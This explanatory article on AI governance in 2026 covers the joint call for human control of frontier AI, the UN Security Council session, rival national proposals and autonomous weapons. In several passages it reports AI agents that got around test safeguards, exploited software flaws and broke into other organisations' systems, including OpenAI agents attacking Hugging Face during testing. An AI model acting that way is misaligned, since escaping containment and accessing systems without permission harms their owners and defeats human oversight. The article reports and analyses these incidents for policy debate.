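Agencies still use "AI" alongside "Super Intelligence", often on the same page. Giella found officials mostly using the new name in early December, but the State Department's page on Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, called the project a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. These may be oversights, but an agency cannot easily rename a research project whose acronym contains "AI".

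The term has spread less outside the federal government. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" regardless of federal usage. Six technology companies, however, signed the White House accord of 29 September, which has "Super Intelligence" in its title, and Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear how many other executives would follow him.

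### One word for two things

The new name is a problem because, by 2026, "superintelligence" was already the usual term for a future technology that many people want to slow down or ban.

The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Bannon. The statement describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. It leaves open questions such as how an inspector would recognise that a company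 was on the way to building superintelligence, and how scientists could agree on the safety of a machine they cannot yet study. It opens by saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and it does not oppose AI in general.

Under the order's definition, the statement becomes a demand to stop developing spam filters. The definition also changes the meaning of Senator Bernie Sanders's call in early December for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Both proposals are about one future kind of machine, but they now sound like plans to abolish software that people use every day, so opponents can dismiss them more easily.

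The new name also makes official statements ambiguous. Kratsios told the Security Council that "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" would secure a prosperous future, according to a transcription by MeriTalk, which spelled Trump's term as one word. He meant that countries should use AI, but in the research sense of the word, he was urging every government to adopt a machine far more intelligent than people. In writing, only a space and two capital letters distinguish Trump's term from the research term. Listeners can't hear them, and Chinese, one of the UN's official languages, has neither capital letters nor spaces between words.

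The name could also work against Trump's purpose, because calling AI "super" may not reassure voters who already distrust it. Giella reported that on 4 December Trump himself said that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Lawmakers can avoid most of the confusion by defining the word in each bill, for instance by listing the abilities that would bring a system under the law. Campaigners and diplomats will have to define it in their own texts too, because a treaty that left "superintelligence" undefined could apply to nearly all software or to no existing system.

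## The case for common safeguards

The leaders who signed the joint call avoided the word "superintelligence" and wrote instead about "frontier AI models" and things such models had already done. The text, about 240 words long, opens with AI's promise for people's lives, science and the economy, then turns to the "serious risks to safety and security" of rapid development without proper management.

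The signatories write that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards of tests, exploited software flaws and entered real computer systems without permission. Most readers in September would have thought of Hugging Face, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing. The signatories add that leading scientists and executives fear development could move faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The text is harder to dismiss as a prediction of doom because it does not mention extinction and cites incidents that had already happened.

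Their central principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They don't define these three terms, and people can have some of them without the rest. For example, engineers might set an agent's goal and read every record of its actions but still be unable to stop it in time.

### How the call came about

Five days before the launch, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The comparison is a fair reply to Trump's charge of a hoax, because the people raising the alarm about AI are the ones making it. However, Norway can stop an arms manufacturer on its soil by withholding licences, whereas none of the leading AI companies is Norwegian, and on his own Støre could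 do little more than restrict what they sold in his country.

So he needed other governments. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reports that he texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The article adds that Carney was discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at around the same time and had proposed a global body for "technology stability".

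### What the signatories ask for

The joint call contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
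- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking from outside that states or companies keep to what they agreed) and convene states when AI models cross certain levels of ability.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because only a government can make a test a legal duty. A company can require a test before its own releases, but it can also drop that requirement when a rival gets ahead. The signatories may well have meant for governments to make the test a legal duty, but they never explicitly ask for that. A company could therefore claim to have met the request by writing a stricter policy for itself.

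Testing before release would not have prevented the July break-in either, because OpenAI was testing its agents when it happened. A useful rule would also have to cover how companies test, including how well they isolate a model from the internet. The July events are a stronger argument for shared incident reports, because once one developer describes how its agents got out, others can look for the same gap in their own systems.

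The signatories' most cautious request is for an institution. States would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but the signatories do not propose that anything must stop. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it came under the UN, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*.

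The signatories also do not ask anyone to slow down. Støre came closer to that in his own remarks at the launch, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. His statement appears in a Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). In it, Stubb said that people could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

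Some news reports made the appeal sound stronger than it is. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the proposed institution would set binding standards, but the signatories wrote only "standards". DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* presented the appeal as partly a barrier against autonomous weapons, which the text does not mention. The Hindustan Times correctly reported that the appeal is not binding and does not create an agency.

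### Who signed

The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September has these names:

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
| Rest of Europe | Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
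| North America and the Pacific | Mark Carney (Canada), Anthony Albanese (Australia) |
| Asia and the Middle East | Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |

The Dutch government published the text on 22 September. That day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission, compared with 20 and the Commission in the Finnish press release. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that another country joined overnight, since the list has 21 names besides von der Leyen's.

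France's position has caused some confusion. Zeff and his co-authors included Macron in an emerging alliance of leaders, and his government had called the Security Council meeting on AI. But no French name appears on the Finnish list, and Stanciuc wrote that France had not signed by 22 September. She also listed Japan and India among the AI powers that had not signed. DCNews noted that Italy and Poland were absent. Sweden was the only Nordic country missing, and no Latin American leader signed at the launch.

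### Guterres on power and pace

Guterres welcomed the joint call on the day of its launch. He also invited outside experts, including those at the leading AI companies, to work with the Scientific Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In his farewell address the next day, he went further than the signatories had.

Guterres's address was about power, and he listed four "great tests" of it: war and peace, the climate, AI, and concentrated wealth, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He described an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, and a growing transfer from people to machines. The two transfers are separate problems, because an AI model could obey its owners perfectly and still leave a few executives with more influence than most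 governments have. Safety testing would do little about that, though independent oversight might do more.

According to News.at's *UNO*, he said AI could advance medicine, science and development. He saw the danger in a lack of accountability and oversight and in opaque decisions, rather than in the technology itself. He also rejected killer robots.

Guterres asked the most of the countries that lead in AI, which he said "must share information on emerging safety risks", cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work towards common safeguards (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). He asked all leaders to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight", and to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI".

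Amodei had used the word "pacing" ten days earlier in his call to "Pace the Frontier", and it goes beyond anything in the joint call. But Guterres asked only to advance the conditions for pacing, which means making a slowdown possible, for instance by giving rivals a way to see each other's progress. He could ask for that without saying that development is too fast today or how fast it should be.

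He also urged AI rivals to manage the risks they share, as the Cold War powers had done. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States made these agreements even though it had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. This precedent weakens the reason Trump gave after meeting Xi for not wanting closer cooperation on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

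The precedent is weaker on enforcement. The Cold War governments owned the weapons they were negotiating over, whereas private companies own most frontier models. Each government could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from the fallout, but training a model leaves no similar evidence in the atmosphere.

### Access to AI's benefits

Most UN members have no frontier AI company to regulate, and many of their governments worry at least as much about being left out of AI's benefits as about its risks. In the joint call, signatories address this concern by seeking stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to those benefits, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for every region.

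Developing countries have asked for more than this. At a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on their continent. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro supporting AI governance centred on the UN and fairer access to the technology for poorer countries. The joint call offers no money, computing power or models. A country with good evaluators can find out whether a foreign model is safe to use, but it still has to get the model from abroad.

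Safety and access can also conflict. Models that anyone can download are often the cheapest for a poor country to use, but their developers cannot recall them after release. A strict testing rule could delay or prevent some of those releases. The signatories do not discuss how to weigh safety against access, and the governments of Kenya and Germany might do so differently.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change, and perhaps an institution for common technical standards, The Irish Times reported. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and regular meetings, then add specific duties in separate protocols, as with the 1992 climate convention. This makes it easier for states to join, but the duties can take many years to arrive,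 and some states may refuse them.

Balakrishnan also wanted "an inclusive process", a real concern for small and poor states. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Støre's preferred route could again leave many countries out. According to SBS, he told Politico that he would be encouraged if the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, took up the subject, because the UN is large and those groups are more focused. A smaller group can probably agree sooner, but the G7 has no members from Africa or Latin America.

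### Why one careful country is not enough

The case for common safeguards is that AI's dangers cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model to attack computers or help make a biological weapon in another. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, concludes that governments may be unable to keep their citizens safe unless they cooperate. Wong gave the same reason for signing the joint call, The Straits Times reported.

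This is also the best answer to Kratsios, who told other governments to regulate for their own people. A national law can keep a dangerous model off the country's market, but it cannot protect the country from someone abroad who uses that model to attack it, or from an AI agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory.

Even the United States could not contain the risk with its own laws. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different AI models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen have taken much of the cheaper business. OpenRouter's customers are only a small part of the market, but the change shows how readily users turn to models that American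 rules on developers would not cover.

Competition then makes it costly to be careful alone. Suppose that two developers, or two countries, each choose between testing thoroughly and racing ahead. Whoever races gains an advantage *g*, and the rival loses the same amount. Racing also adds a danger with an expected cost of *r* to each of them. Measured from the situation in which both are careful, the results for each side are:

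- only you race: *g* − *r*
- only your rival races: −*g* − *r*
- both race: −2*r*

Whatever your rival does, racing changes your own result by *g* − *r*. If *g* is 3 and *r* is 2, racing leaves you better off by 1, and the same holds for your rival. But if you both race, the advantages cancel out and each of you loses 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the better choice for itself but both end up worse off than if they had held back. A common rule that both sides obey would avoid the loss. Guterres raised the same danger on 16 September when he warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", Asianet Newsable reported.

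Trump disagrees about the size of *r*, which he believes is close to zero. If he is right, racing is the right choice and a common rule gains nothing. If *r* is larger than *g* and everyone knows it, each side will hold back for its own sake. A binding rule matters most between these cases, when the danger is serious but each side still expects to gain more by racing. Even without such a rule, shared incident reports could help by giving both sides a better estimate of *r*.

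Voluntary promises have not changed the incentives much. *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, a February 2026 column in Mint, illustrates this with the names of the international AI summits. The first, in Britain in 2023, was a "Safety" summit. The word was gone from the title in Seoul, and the later themes were "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. The column adds that the United States and China can each use the other's speed as an excuse for not slowing down. Summit titles are weak evidence of what governments do, but the prisoner's dilemma would lead one to expect both countries to use that excuse.

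### The missing powers

The case for common safeguards is weakest in its hope that the countries that matter most will accept them. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal report, the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI that others develop, and many analysts think a world standards body would have little effect without American and Chinese support. The signatories are still entitled to object to a danger they live with, even if they would lose little by restraint, but the restraint would have to come from others.

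The United States and China have opposite reasons to refuse a slowdown that binds them both. The Brussels Times pointed out that it would preserve the American lead just as China was catching up. Trump sees no reason to share that lead.

Stubb answered in his Politico interview that some form of guardrails would be in both countries' interest. He may be right, but in a prisoner's dilemma both sides have an interest in restraint and still race because neither can count on the other.

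The signatories have some power of their own through their markets. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, would rather see governments enforce such laws than spend years on a treaty, cash.ch reported. If Canada, Australia and the other signatories adopted similar rules, fewer developers could ignore them. But a developer could still train a model in California or Hangzhou and use it internally without selling it in those markets, and the July break-in began with models that were still in testing.

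## Other proposals from Britain, France, China and the AI companies

Britain, France and China all asked for international rules on AI in the autumn of 2026, but none had signed the joint call when it launched. All three hold a veto in the Security Council. The executives who addressed the Council on 23 September also disagreed, especially about AI models that anyone can download.

### Britain and the G20

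Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and planned to pursue it through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the plan to the Security Council. Miliband said the technology leaders were admitting that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

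Burnham gave more detail on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

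The G20 has a clear advantage over the joint call because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Washington could block the compact there as easily as it could veto a Council resolution. Burnham would probably have to give up any mandatory test to win Trump's agreement.

That may be why Britain did not sign the joint call, since a host that needs Washington's consent has reason to avoid texts Washington dislikes. In February 2025 Britain and the United States had also refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, which British officials said lacked practical clarity on global governance.

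Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December 2026, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. Kratsios, by contrast, had told other governments to regulate at home instead of together. Burnham's approach would delay regulation, because a British law could put duties on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, without waiting for 20 other members to agree.

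### France, dependence and the Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron worried as much about who owns AI as about whether it is safe. He proposed a jointly funded open-source model. In AI, "open-source" usually means that the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Macron also refused to be a "vassal", a word he had used in 2023 when he said that being an ally of the United States did not mean being its vassal.

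A shared model would let countries split a cost that few can afford alone, as European states have done with the CERN physics laboratory since 1954. Governments could run the model on their own computers, so no foreign company could cut them off or change the terms. It would do little for safety in itself, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

Macron also called for children to be protected. Rules for frontier models would miss much of what parents worry about, because a chatbot far below any capability threshold can still harm a lonely teenager. Protecting children therefore requires other rules, such as age limits and duties on the companies that run the services.

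France got its own text seven weeks later. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those who signed on 9 November:

| Group | First signatories of the Paris call |
|---|---|
| Heads of state and government | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies based in the United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face |
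| Companies based in Europe | Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn |
| Companies based elsewhere | Cohere (Canada), Sakana AI (Japan) |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

The United States, Britain and China did not join the Paris call. Of the six governments that did, all but France had already signed the joint call. The Paris call added company signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the international framework, which their own government had stayed out of, but Google, Meta and every Chinese developer did not. The Paris call remained open to others.

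The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control as the main concerns. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. They looked to an existing network of government testing institutes for technical help. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in 2024.

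This is more practical than the joint call, because a standard format would let an official in Nairobi compare two companies' results. But the signatories did not say who decides which findings are sensitive, and a company is likely to label embarrassing findings as sensitive. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That means obeying the AI Act in the EU, but it requires nothing in countries whose authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

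### What China asked for

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI needed steadily better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, The Indian Express reported. He also wanted technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Both positions were closer to the joint call than to Trump's position.

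Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the UN, directed most of his criticism at the United States without naming it. He condemned major powers that sought "digital hegemony" through monopoly, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) quotes his objection to exclusive "small circles" (小圈子) that force countries to pick a side. He argued that such blocs would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would endanger security.

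Chinese officials had been making this case all summer. In July President Xi Jinping spoke against one country dominating AI. At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he backed the UN's work on AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ през 2026 г.* (2026). *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides* (Zhang, 2026) reported that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, also defined digital sovereignty in July as the right to "independently choose AI products".

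Jia's version of sovereignty suits China's exports, much as the version Kratsios presented in India suits American ones. Kratsios wanted governments to adopt American technology, and Jia told them that nobody may stop them from buying from China.

China made one specific proposal on testing, a global standard and system for assessing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. It asked for this in a position paper for UN talks on cybersecurity in July, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). In the same paper, China opposed technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements". The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which date from October 2022, are a likely target.

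### Why China did not sign the joint call

On 15 September, six days before the launch, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had always supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. The joint call came from two NATO members, and most of its signatories were European countries or American allies, so China may have seen it as the work of another exclusive group.

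That explanation is incomplete. The signatories, including Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, asked UN members to explore a new institution together. China has also signed texts from outside the UN, including the declaration of the first AI safety summit in Britain in 2023 and the 2025 Paris statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign.

The contents of the joint call probably mattered more. Its signatories wanted independent experts to have enough access to each model to judge its risks, and they wanted an institution that might enable verification. China's testing proposal would give countries a common standard, which each could apply with its own inspectors. Admitting foreign inspectors would be a much larger concession for the Chinese government, which supervises its AI companies closely and suspects the United States of trying to hold them back.

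The joint call also omitted China's main demand, the lifting of export controls, though its signatories promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. China can expect more support for that demand in the General Assembly, where developing countries hold most of the votes, than among Washington's allies. Fu raised the issue again in November, telling the Security Council that states should not overstretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, according to El Balad's *الصين: على البشرية استخدام التقنيات الناشئة وإدارتها بطريقة مسؤولة*.

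China is also promoting a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025 and offered to host in Shanghai. If states created a new body like the one described in the joint call, there would be less need for China's organization.

If states proposed the same tests and outside access under a UN body, China's response would help show whether it objects to inspection or only to the forum.

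### The Security Council session of 23 September

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the 2023 meeting, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned against leaving AI's development "solely to private-sector actors", the United Nations record shows.

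In 2026 France justified the session by arguing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the Center on International Cooperation noted. Its foreign minister, Barrot, compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age and said that states must now regulate AI as they had the atom. Four outside speakers then asked for these measures:

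- **Yoshua Bengio**, co-chair of the Scientific Panel: licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and reporting of all security incidents under a common definition.
- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI: standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, which accountable governments would write through democratic processes.
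- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways of evaluating and verifying models that keep pace with development, and mandatory notice of incidents that affect global security.
- **Clément Delangue** of Hugging Face: more transparency, with stronger standards for monitoring AI and disclosing incidents, and a place for open models.

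All four wanted companies to disclose incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident, which the rest of a reporting system depends on. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Someone has to decide whether that is one incident or many, and whether a company must report an agent that gets into someone else's computer but does no damage. If each company decides for itself, the one with the broadest definition will report more incidents and look the most dangerous.

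### Bengio's licences

The signatories of the joint call wanted models tested before release. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio also wanted developers to prove that a system is "safe to train". A regulator could then intervene before a dangerous model existed, even if the company meant to use it only internally.

Such proof is hard to supply because nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet. The evidence would have to come from smaller models, the plan for training and the safeguards around it. Bengio told the Council that the companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. If he is right, an honest regulator would have to refuse a licence to the next frontier model. His proposal would then work as a halt until researchers found a solution, although he didn't describe it that way.

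He compared frontier AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and wanted AI companies to carry compulsory insurance, as in those fields. An insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Insurance would partly answer the objection to Trump's reliance on the courts, which is that a company might be unable to pay for the harm it caused. But it would work only for accidents small enough for insurers to cover. Governments have had to cap the liability of nuclear operators because no private insurer would take on the worst case.

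The Panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend policies, so these requests were Bengio's own. He also wanted countries to work together on AI that is "safe by design", the kind of AI that LawZero, the non-profit he founded, works on.

### Altman and the question of who writes the standards

Altman described two ways AI could go badly wrong. People could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its view of the world on everyone else. Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* reported that he wanted to guard against loss of control by having safety techniques advance at least as fast as the models' abilities. On the second risk, he said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

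Two days earlier, OpenAI had asked the United States to take the lead on standards. The two requests are compatible if the United States, which has the most advanced developers and therefore the most expertise, starts the work and other countries join as equals. They are harder to reconcile if American standards become the world's by default, because one country would then have much of the influence that Altman warned about and that Fu would presumably call digital hegemony.

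Altman's speech raises a similar difficulty. He wanted standards from governments that are accountable to the people they serve, which by most definitions excludes China's. But standards written only by democracies would leave out the most important rival, and Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Altman also recalled rival countries coming together before over a powerful new technology.

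The more immediate problem was that the United States did not want the role. Trump rejected global control the day after OpenAI's request, and Kratsios did the same in the chamber where Altman spoke.

### Amodei's ban and Delangue's open models

dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei advised the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The choice is shrewd because all five permanent members already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce that convention, using an AI system for verification.

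The convention already covers any means, so a ban that repeated it for AI would change little. Terrorists would ignore it, and resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw their attempts. To be useful, an agreement would have to require each state to make AI developers test whether their models can help build a biological weapon, and block any such help. That would involve the common tests Amodei wanted, which are more contentious than the ban. He also wanted requirements to become stricter as computing power grows, according to EFE's *Anthropic alerta en ONU de riesgos de IA* (2026).

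Delangue said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers are better equipped than defenders and a handful of companies and countries leave all the others behind. He argued that attacks may increasingly come from closed, proprietary systems, while defenders rely on open tools that they can afford and run privately, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

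He had a strong example in Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, The Indian Express reported. A safeguard that makes a model refuse to discuss an attack can hurt the defender without restraining the attacker, in this case another company's runaway agents.

His argument holds better for computer security than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it within days, and the same AI model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the owner. A vaccine takes months to develop and produce even in an emergency, and people then have to receive it. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, so a rule against helping with biological weapons is much harder for an open model to meet than for one that runs only on its developer's computers.

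A common test could allow for both points by leaving most models free to download and restricting the release of weights only when evaluators find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. Even this rule would need careful negotiation, because Macron wants to pay for an open model and Fu asked countries to support open-source technology. A broad restriction on open models could therefore meet opposition from two permanent members of the Council besides the United States.

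### Whether the companies want rules that suit them

Each executive's proposals suited his business. Amodei sells access to closed models with built-in safeguards, which common tests would favour. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, spoke in favour of them. OpenAI would find one set of American-led standards cheaper to follow than 20 foreign ones. Strict rules could also keep out small competitors, and warnings that a product is dangerously powerful can also help advertise it.

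The companies' record gives some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models. While he publicly called for regulation, OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed a California bill on safety duties for frontier developers, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic's record is better, since it endorsed the narrower law California passed in 2025. Bengio asked for licences at the Security Council, but the executives' proposals did not include them.

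Bengio told the Council that he understood why many people suspected a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the AI agents' behaviour. This is a good reason to believe the danger exists, because the evidence no longer depends on the companies' word. It doesn't settle which rules are best, and the companies' interests still matter to that question.

Some of their proposals would also work against their own interests. Mandatory incident reports would oblige companies to publicise their failures, and Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (2026). Delangue, who asked for disclosure, headed the company that had suffered the break-in. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere later signed the Paris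 call alongside OpenAI, and would have had little reason to do so if they had expected the call's standards to shut them out.

Bengio disputed the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, and added that nobody should count on them to do so. Altman and Amodei told the Council that their companies would slow down for safety. Altman added that OpenAI had already done so on its own, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. That supports Bengio's point that a company has a choice. But each chief executive would still decide for himself when the danger was great enough to slow down, while judging a product his company had spent billions of dollars to build.

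Governments can accept the companies' evidence without writing rules that protect those companies from competition. California's 2025 law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups most of the paperwork. An international standard could use a similar threshold, as long as it also covered any small developer whose model was as dangerous as a large developer's.

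## The dispute over killer robots

Guterres and Trump talked about different kinds of dangerous robots on 22 September. Guterres said that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines", Boston 25 News reported. He meant weapons that armies deliberately deploy and that then choose their own targets. Trump mocked people who say that "robots are going to attack us", a fear of machines turning on humanity.

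An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its owners want and still be the kind Guterres rejects, so Trump could be right that no robot will ever rebel and still not have answered him. An AI model acting against its operators is a separate danger, since it could do harm without any weapon. But Guterres had encouraged confusion between the two. In one sentence of the same speech, he warned of AI agents "going rogue" and of autonomous weapons moving "from science fiction to military reality", according to Mint.

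### From approving each strike to setting an area

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon need not look like a robot or contain any AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous weapons because a pilot makes every choice. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

Human involvement comes in degrees. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone into a valley to destroy enemy tanks, and a farmer there is driving a tractor that looks like a tank on the drone's heat camera.

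| Degree | What the person does | What could save the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Watches the video, picks a target and steers the drone into it | The pilot recognises a tractor |
| Approval of each strike | Looks at each target the software has found and says yes or no | The operator sees the software's mistake and refuses |
| Power to cancel | Can stop an attack within 20 seconds of the software announcing it | The operator is watching and reacts in time |
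| Area and target type only | Sets the valley, a two-hour limit and "tanks" before launch | Only the software, since nobody is watching |

By the usual definition, the drone becomes autonomous once the operator can only cancel an attack, because it will then attack if nobody does anything. In practice the distinction is less clear. An operator who could study the picture if requests came once an hour will probably just press "yes" if they come every ten seconds. And if the valley has had no civilians for months, a drone given only an area and a target type may endanger fewer people there than a piloted one would over a busy town.

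### What armies use now

Militaries have had autonomous weapons for decades, if the definition includes machines that attack objects. The American Phalanx gun can, by itself, detect and shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source.

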